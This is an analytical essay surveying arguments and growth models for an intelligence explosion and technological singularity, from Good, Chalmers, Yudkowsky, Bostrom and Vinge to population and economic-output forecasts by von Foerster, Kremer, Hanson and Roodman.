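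For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The thesis states the premise missing from Good's argument and rules out the shrinking gains that stalled at 21%. Chalmers thought that denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and he later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

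Someone could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still expect intelligence to rise slowly, with plenty of time to react. Chalmers allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The proportionality thesis also sets the size of each step without saying how long it takes. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last and took ten years to build, a tenfold gain would take about 250 years.

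### Yudkowsky and the returns on thinking

Sandberg had reviewed models of technological growth and found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to identify what such a model would need to measure. He calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

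He introduces the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because the reaction needed the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the time each round of fission takes can matter as much as the gain per round.

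Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI. If k is well below 1, progress fizzles out. In many computing problems, steady gains in performance take exponentially more work, so w units of work return about log(w). For w = 1,000, the return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that to the original work and trying again returns 6.915, and further rounds barely change the result. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, without anyone having to build new chip factories first, there is an intelligence explosion.

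Yudkowsky bases his case for an intelligence explosion partly on the evolution of the human brain. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, he argues, evolution should have slowed drastically. Natural selection also didn't become more intelligent along the way, whereas a self-improving AI would bring more intelligence to each new step.

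He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It compares two intervals in a single lineage, and much of what *Homo sapiens* achieved came from accumulated culture rather than a better brain. There is also a selection effect, because only a species whose ancestors kept getting smarter would be around to ask the question. What was easy for natural selection may also be hard for engineers, or the other way round. The fossil record is reasonable evidence against a barrier just above the ape level, but weaker evidence about what lies above the human level.

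His other argument is that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Farming, science and computers all produced large returns, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic methods their neurons use. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. That is a good reason to expect human growth rates to be a poor guide, but it doesn't show how large the returns would be.

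### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself supplies most of it.

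After the crossover, optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's own intelligence, A. If recalcitrance is constant, the speed of improvement is proportional to A, which gives p = 1 and exponential growth. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/A, then p = 2 and the formula has a finite-time singularity. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to A, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows only linearly, even though the machine is making all the improvements itself.

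The formula implies that machines taking over the research isn't enough to cause an explosion. It is less useful for predictions, because nobody has an independent measure of recalcitrance, and anyone can explain slow progress afterwards by saying recalcitrance must have been high. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low around the human level, since a program that got that far could improve quickly by moving to more hardware.

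### One system or a whole economy

Hanson expects AI to speed up growth a great deal, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly about where improvements come from. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view (Hanson hadn't confirmed that the description was fair), progress in AI depends on contributions from across the world economy. Any single AI would be a tiny part of an economy of more than seven billion people, even once it reached human-level ability. AI would take over more of the economy's thinking as it got cheaper, and growth would rise gradually. In 1998, Hanson forecast an economy that doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. Even with growth that fast, no single system would get far ahead of the others.

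Yudkowsky replies that the record of a human economy can't settle the matter, since all of its growth came from brains that stayed the same. He also objects that Hanson's 1998 model treats machines as substitutes for skilled workers and omits the possibility of a machine smarter than any existing person, which might invent something smarter still. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, from the period of their debate, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if engineers at Intel had to use computers from 1998. He argues that their progress would not drop to the 1998 level, because computers are only one input to the work and the engineers' brains, which matter more, would be unaffected. On this view, today's feedback from better chips to better chip design is weak, and it becomes strong only once it also improves the designers themselves.

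Each of them may be right about a different question, since whether returns are high enough for explosive growth is separate from whether one system captures them. Yudkowsky asks whether a single AI or "a global population of AIs" could go critical. High returns could produce an explosion spread over thousands of firms that trade and copy from each other. To pull ahead, one system would also need to find most of its improvements itself and keep them from rivals.

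### The software loop

By 2026, the argument had moved from a single self-improving program to automated research inside AI companies. The most prominent recent version is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

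In their loop, better AI systems add to the research workforce by doing more of the tasks, faster and to a higher standard, and that workforce then produces still better systems. Earlier technologies also fed back into their own development. Computer chips, for example, run the software used to design new chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs because it would substitute for the researchers on a growing share of the work, so each advance would speed up more of the process.

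They concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and methods behind AI systems, because they expect a loop of software improvement to start before one that depends on better hardware. AI systems are already improving quickly at software research. A company can also use an improved model for research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Focusing on software avoids the least believable part of Solomonoff's model, which required hardware prices to collapse within months.

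Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large the workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) per day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher-day, that computing power could supply 20 million researcher-days of work every day. They allow for a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

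The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's and that the company uses all of this capacity for research, leaving none for customers. It is also only a count of researchers. Twenty million competent researchers might not find what one exceptional researcher would, and they would often duplicate each other's work. Even so, the estimate weakens Hanson's point that any one AI is tiny compared with the economy. The more relevant comparison is with the number of people who do AI research, and a single company could outnumber them with copies of one model.

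Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** In fields from agriculture to drug development, researchers have needed more and more labour to keep progress at the same rate. Estimates of the returns to research effort (r) suggest that the loop could overcome this, but they are very uncertain.
- **Compute and data.** Researchers need computing power to test ideas and data to train models. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a fixed supply of chips could stop the explosion. AI systems can generate their own practice data in mathematics and coding, where checking answers is quick, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.
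- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** The remaining human work could hold up everything else. Nobody has good data on which tasks these will be.
- **Processes that take time.** A large training run can last three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but it is unclear how far that can go.

The last of these is the generation time, which is central to Ord's analysis and plays the same role as the delayed neutrons in Chicago. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with the evidence so far, but they say the productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to trigger one. This claim is much more careful than Good's "unquestionably". It is also easier to test, because companies can measure how much faster their research goes as AI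 does more of it.

### Who finds it plausible

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies, and nine were from universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first help with programming, then take on parts of a research project, and eventually run whole projects. They disagreed about what would follow. Researchers from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the leading companies.

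The split is hard to interpret because company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is common and profitable.

The sample probably overstates how widely AI researchers share the concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 157 did not take part. They found many of the 25 participants through publications and workshops on topics such as self-improving AI, or through personal recommendations. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion was a process leading to "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which is milder than the rising growth rate that Yudkowsky, and Chan and colleagues, have in mind. A researcher could agree that such a process is possible without believing that the growth rate would keep rising.

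The interviews also bear on Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the systems best at AI research for their own use, most often citing competitive advantage. Others expected the need for revenue to push companies to release them. If companies hold back their best systems, improvements would spread through the economy more slowly than Hanson's view requires, and one company would be more likely to pull ahead.

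One company scientist defended the word "singularity" even though people mock it. The scientist thought of it as an "event horizon" because they couldn't picture what would come of building something that improved itself so quickly.

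## Vinge: a limit on what humans can foresee

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, first described the singularity as a problem for writers. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, in which he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge thought this prospect already made it impossible to write realistically about an interstellar future.

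The image combines two parts of a black hole. No light escapes from inside the event horizon, so an outsider can't see in. The Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict both break down at the singularity in the centre. Vinge put the same gap in knowledge into his novel *Across Realtime*, in which the rest of humanity disappears while the characters are sealed off from time, leaving them to guess what happened.

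In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the unknowable millions of years in the future, but careful extrapolation now placed it much sooner. The essay relies on analogies and doesn't set out a formal argument, but its reasoning seems to be that people can forecast human affairs, to the extent they can, because they can roughly work out what other people will want and do. They can't do that for a mind much greater than their own, so on this view forecasts fail once such minds shape events.

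Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and Vinge doubts that anyone could keep it locked up. Still, a person with enough time could follow its thoughts. "Strong superhumanity" would mean a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. His limit on foresight depends mostly on strong superhumanity, because speed alone would make events hard to keep up with but still understandable afterwards.

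### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge lists four ways in which greater intelligence could arrive:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

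The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computers. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Vinge expected combining people and machines to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He proposed letting mixed human-computer teams into chess tournaments, and thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else.

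If people become more intelligent, they may also foresee more. In an online discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is therefore a horizon that people never reach, because it moves away as they advance. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he doubted that the same "us" would be there afterwards. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child may include everything the embryo was, but "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word for so large a change. His answer leaves the limit on foresight in place for people who stay as they are, which is the case that matters to forecasters today.

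### What "unknowable" could mean

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. He published their comments as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, with replies from Vinge and two weeks of open discussion. Vinge noticed that this group mostly objected to his calling superhuman minds unknowable, whereas critics elsewhere usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine.

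The word can cover three claims:

- **Particular events.** Nobody can foresee what greater minds will invent or decide, or when.
- **General direction.** Nobody can foresee even roughly what kind of world they will produce.
- **The end of human affairs.** People stop being the ones who run history, and may not survive.

In his 1993 abstract, Vinge makes the third claim outright, writing that shortly after people create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". This forecast is about the world after the singularity, so it conflicts with the claim that nobody can foresee the general direction. His predictions that progress would become much faster and that greater minds would copy and merge parts of themselves conflict with that claim too.

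Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Vinge didn't accept that conclusion. In his essay, he compares humans to people who set off an avalanche and can still choose the starting conditions, though he admits that the right nudge may be hard to identify. When Hanson complained that "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the transition is slow, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

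In the same replies, Vinge gave a milder version that he called very credible, in which superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He still felt drawn to the strong version but said he had no "killer argument" for it. He also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by unconscious processes.

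### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The claim about particular events is the hardest to deny. Anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play those moves and be as good as the champion. Weaker opponents therefore can't foresee all the champion's moves, though they may guess some obvious ones.

A club chess player can easily foresee the result of a game against a champion. A champion rated 2,800 is a thousand-to-one favourite against a club player rated 1,600. As the gap in ratings widens, the weaker player can say less about the moves, but everyone can be more confident about who will win. Greater intelligence can therefore make some forecasts easier.

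The chess forecast works because spectators know what the champion wants, and because no equally strong player is trying to stop the champion. In a match between two champions, knowing that both want to win is little help in predicting the winner. The outcome of a conflict among several superhuman minds with opposed aims would be just as hard to predict.

Bostrom thought people might know a superintelligence's aims, because they would be the ones building it. If they made no serious mistake, it would have the values they gave it and the power to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold and predict that the world will settle into one of a few matching states. Bostrom admitted that the details might still be impossible to predict. For example, someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible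 might have no idea what arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure.

Much depends on the condition about mistakes. Vinge argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. If he was right, the builders' values are a poor guide to what the machines will do. Knowing a mind's aims does help people forecast the direction it will take, but they would have to find out those aims first.

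### Limits that apply to every mind

Some forecasts about a superintelligence don't require knowing its aims. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics and mathematics restrict it too. No machine appears able to send signals faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Researchers derived this result only in 1982, from principles known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Human researchers can keep finding limits like these without knowing what future technology will look like.

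Vinge had suggested that after the singularity, any goal people could state and objectively measure might be achievable. He now accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach. This concession helps forecasting only a little, because ruling out faster-than-light travel still leaves an enormous range of possible societies. Nielsen wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future political and economic institutions.

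Economic constraints bear more directly on what people want to know. The philosopher Max More expected a superintelligence to need money, cooperation from slower people and organisations, and time for experiments to finish. Bostrom added that if many independent minds compete, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Hanson later wrote an article on the economics of the singularity, and he quotes Vinge as praising its "spectacular insights" but adding that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part. Economics seems most useful while separate agents own things and trade. If minds merge and divide freely, as Vinge expected, even counting the agents becomes difficult.

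### Goldfish, butterflies and lions

Vinge sometimes compared people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish can't think abstractly. People have language and general concepts, so someone could explain a greater mind to them at least in outline, even if slowly. Hanson added in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) that if superintelligences were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, this would suggest a terrible failing in the sciences of mind.

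People also already deal with things that no individual understands. Damien Sullivan gives the example of the Boeing 747 in the posts by Finney and colleagues. A large company does more thinking than any person could, and its chief executive makes decisions based on the result. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman achievements, the singularity has already happened. But companies are much easier to predict than a new kind of mind because they are made up of people with familiar motives.

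The programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects predict people in the ways that matter to the insects. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have done well by living close to people. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about superhumans while missing nearly all of their mental life.

Finney's example shows that prediction doesn't require understanding, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Natural selection gave insects their useful reactions over many generations, as badly adapted ones died. People meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have no such history of selection behind them, and might not get a second attempt.

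Shanahan (2012) gives a different reason for expecting greater minds to be inscrutable. He cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. The point is that understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture. A machine descended from human-level AI might share even less with us than a lion does. But zoologists don't share a lion's form of life, and they can still predict that a hungry lion will hunt. Wittgenstein's point is therefore a better reason to doubt that we would understand superhumans from the inside than to doubt every forecast about them.

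### How much depends on speed

In *Singularity*, a post to the discussion, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might be hard to imagine after a billion more years of technology. Vinge's radical claim was that the same change would probably take only a few years once superhuman AI appeared.

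The faster the change, the less chance people would have to correct their forecasts as new evidence came in. If it took weeks rather than a century, they would have to rely on what they had worked out beforehand.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would speed up. Natural selection has to test each change in the real world, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Computers that simulated possibilities even faster would bring another leap of the same kind.

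Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that progress became much faster over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although human brains ran at the same speed. He added that in the following century, processors became much faster without much increase in economic growth. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, since their total power was still small compared with that of human brains. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the same rate, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

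Vinge didn't give a model that could settle the question. Hanson eventually gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. His complaint is unfair to the milder claim about understanding, but he was right that the analogy gives no rate.

A loss of foresight also doesn't imply the end of human affairs. Nielsen observed that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they occupy different niches. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might coexist, perhaps because superhumans preferred to live somewhere like the surface of a neutron star. He still worried about second- and third-rate superhumans who got stuck in human territory. Whether people keep any control depends on what the superhumans want and what they compete for. A forecaster who doesn't know these things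 can't rule out either outcome.

### Vinge's own doubts

Vinge treated the singularity as the most likely of several futures. His 1993 essay described how it might fail to happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the time could have as much as ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain. Designing new hardware might then become too complex to automate, and progress in computing would level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He compared this to the golden age forecast by the biologist Gunther Stent, which would also end progress.

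In 1998, Vinge suggested a possible software barrier, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The maximum effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so exponentially better chips would bring only linear gains. He didn't claim that this was true, and he admitted that he hadn't defined "effectiveness" well enough to measure it.

Vinge would bet on the barrier if programmers went on designing large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering, but he thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods. Neural networks, which developers train on data instead of specifying every step, look much more like the second approach.

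During the discussion, Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very fast transition through widely distributed computing first. He put no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* includes a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

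Vinge was more dogmatic in claiming that people could not choose to stop. He wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation gives such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. The argument depends on rivals being unable to agree on a ban and check that the others are keeping to it.

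## Singularity dates calculated from population, output and evolution

Vinge based his dates on the progress of computers. Other writers have calculated dates from much older records: world population, economic output, and lists of turning points in evolution and history. They look for a rule that describes how growth sped up in the past, then extend it into the future to see where it breaks down or what kind of growth comes next.

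### Henry Adams and the square root of 300

The American historian Henry Adams tried this in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay signed on 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from physics, where enough heat or pressure changes a substance from one phase to another, as from ice to water to steam. Adams believed that acceleration moved human thought through phases in the same way. He estimated that society had a thousand times more power at its disposal in 1900 than in 1800, which is ten doublings in a century.

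To calculate dates, he needed a phase with fairly clear limits. He chose the Mechanical Phase, which he dated from 1600, around the time of Galileo and Francis Bacon, to 1900. He then assumed a "law of squares", in which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the phase before. By the same rule in reverse, each phase lasts the square root of the number of years that the previous one lasted.

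| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

Adams wrote that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He also considered a Mechanical Phase lasting a hundred years longer, which would move the end of the Ethereal Phase to about 2025. His arithmetic is right, since a 400-year Mechanical Phase would end in 2000, the next phase would last 20 years and the last about four and a half.

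Adams's square-root rule doesn't work, because its result depends on the unit of time. Adams counted in years. If he had counted the same 300 years as 3,600 months, the Electric Phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905. If he had counted in centuries, it would have lasted until 2073. And if he had kept taking square roots, the phases would have shrunk towards one year each, so the series would never have reached a final date. He got a limit in 1921 only because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase.

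Adams was vague about what would happen at the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, like the one the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with consequences as surprising as water turning to vapour. He left it to physicists to find a proper formula.

### An infinite population on Friday the 13th

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for population growth with a more solid basis. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to a logistic curve. The three argued that people differ from most animals because they communicate. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, but people can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, so a larger population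 might grow faster.

They tested this idea by letting the growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The result, with t as the year, was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The data typically lie within about 7% of this curve. The exponent of 0.99 is their k, so the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01. As in the earlier example with p = 2, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the population becomes infinite.

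*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives population estimates for 1960 and 1990 that can be compared with the formula's results. The last two actual figures below are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Yearly growth in the formula | Population in the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 2.7% | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
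| 2000 | 3.7% | 6.88 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 14.4% | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

For three decades, the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then, the growth rate had already begun to fall, although the formula implied that it would keep rising. According to Open Philanthropy, the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

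The formula gives an infinite population near the end of 2026, and the authors chose Friday, 13 November. The exact day was a joke, since they gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect a literally infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. The authors argued that technology had always made it possible to feed more people, so their descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted society to control its population by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. They therefore expected population growth to stop following the formula before the date, by choice if possible.

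The formula, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper gives the playful explanation that people so far back could hardly have communicated.

They were more serious about how well the date could be predicted. With the formula and the population figures available in his time, they said, Charlemagne could have calculated the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the error was down to about ten years. As a share of the time remaining, the error fell much less, from roughly a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about 15% in 1960.

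Forecasts of this kind may never become precise. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model of AI progress in which improvements arrive at random and come faster as capability rises. Even if an observer knew every parameter of the model, their uncertainty about the date, as a share of the time remaining, would not disappear as the explosion approached. The paper, written in October 2026, also notes that the date predicted in 1960 is a month away and the population is still finite.

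### Kremer: more people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a formula and a loose idea about coalitions. Kremer, an economist, supplied a mechanism that could produce the same curve. It has three parts:

1. Land is limited, so adding people to the same land with the same technology lowers the income of each.
2. When incomes rise above subsistence, people have more surviving children, and the population grows until incomes fall back. The level of technology therefore determines how many people the world can support.
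3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas.

Write P for population, A for the level of technology and g for the research productivity of one person. The third part then gives

growth rate of A = gP

Better technology supports more people, and how many more depends on α, which measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. In general,

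growth rate of P = gP/(1 − α), so dP/dt = gP²/(1 − α)

The population appears twice on the right-hand side, once because people have children and once because they have ideas, so this is growth with p = 2.

The exponent p doesn't have to be exactly 2. In Kremer's basic model, each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage, but he also considers the case where each one adds a fixed amount. The growth rate of population would then be proportional to roughly P^(2/3), so p would be about 1.67 and growth would still be hyperbolic.

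The mechanism applies to the whole world, or to any region cut off from the rest, so Kremer doesn't claim that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use inventions from anywhere.

To test the model, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. His simplest regression gives

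yearly growth in per cent = 0.524 × population in billions,

with a constant so close to zero that it makes no practical difference. A world of one billion people should therefore grow at about 0.5% a year, and a world of three billion at about 1.6%. The earliest figures are guesses based on archaeology, but Kremer found a strong relationship even when he used only the data since 200 BC. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so presumably more people to begin with, had advanced faster. This comparison is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single world curve.

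If the regression held forever, a population starting from its 1960 level would become infinite in about 2023, but Kremer does not conclude that this will happen. By his formula, the population of 1980 should have been growing at 2.3% a year, but it grew at 1.8% a year during the following decade. He thought this was because population takes time to respond to better technology. If technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise before the population catches up, and above a certain income people choose to have fewer children. Rising incomes then slow population growth without famine or environmental collapse.

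In Kremer's fuller model, explosive growth can give way to steady growth of population, technology and income, because the feedback loop weakens when extra output no longer leads to extra inventors. Unlike the 1960 formula, the model explains why explosive growth would end and what might replace it.

### Hanson: a new kind of growth every so often

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) proposed that a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last, describes history better than a single smooth hyperbola. He revised the paper several times up to the end of 2000, and the numbers below come from the May 2000 version.

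Hanson used estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had calculated those for early periods from population figures. Hanson replaced the oldest of these with newer estimates of prehistoric population based partly on genetic evidence, which gave him a series of 54 points covering two million years. In his preferred model, three kinds of growth account for nearly all of the series. He added a fourth for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains before humans existed.

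| What grows | Doubling time | When it became dominant | How many times faster than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not applicable |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time that industry would eventually reach in Hanson's model. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. The model accounts for the difference by letting an old and a new kind of growth mix for a time. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was slow, and in the model it was only about half complete by 2020.

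Hanson then asked what would happen if the pattern repeated once more. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of about 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

The precision depends on Hanson's choice of model. He also tried adding four exponentials together, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. That version splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps, so its past speed-ups vary much more, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. In later versions he kept the faster end of this range. The abstract of his final version gives a doubling time in "days, not years", and in his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*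 he put it at a month or less.

Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would start by assuming that the economy grows by about the same factor in each mode. A new mode should then start once industry has produced as much growth as hunting or farming did. In his preferred model this had already happened by 1996, so the transition was overdue. The four-exponential version gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, with 2162 as an outlier based on brain size. He settled on "within the next century".

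The human economy has had only two past transitions, and a third is based on animal brains, a different measure, so nobody can say much about a typical transition. Hanson writes in his abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. His modes fit better than a single hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, but they also have many more adjustable parameters, which alone would improve the fit.

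Each mode in Hanson's model is an ordinary exponential, so nothing becomes infinite. He expects a jump to a faster exponential, and suggests as a possible explanation that some ways of growing become available only once the economy is large or dense enough to support them. The model doesn't identify what would drive the next mode.

### Roodman: chances in place of a single date

All these curves leave out chance. A plague, a war or a lucky run of inventions can move an economy off its path, and if growth speeds up further growth, an early disturbance can shift the date of an explosion by centuries. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), builds this uncertainty into the model. It treats the history of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as one of many paths that might have happened.

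In Roodman's model, output tends to grow at a rate that depends on its current level, and random shocks raise or lower it. Roodman estimated how strongly growth depends on the level of output, and how large the shocks are, from data going back to 10,000 BC and earlier. If larger economies have tended to grow faster, output in the model would reach infinity in finite time even without shocks. The shocks make each simulated path reach infinity at a different date, so the model produces a range of dates, while the older formulas produced only one.

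Starting from the output of 2019, Roodman found that an explosion was practically certain, with half of the simulated futures exploding by 2047. A later version of the paper, Roodman (2026), gives the same median year. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports a 50% chance in the model that yearly growth reaches at least 30% by 2043. Standard projections assume about 3% or less.

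Roodman says that the range of believable futures "seems wide", but the past fits the model so closely that it is hard to judge how wide. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them. If the model's spread were right, only about a fifth would fall in that band. The real economy has therefore been less erratic than the simulated ones, at least on the long timescales that the older data can show, and the model may exaggerate the role of chance.

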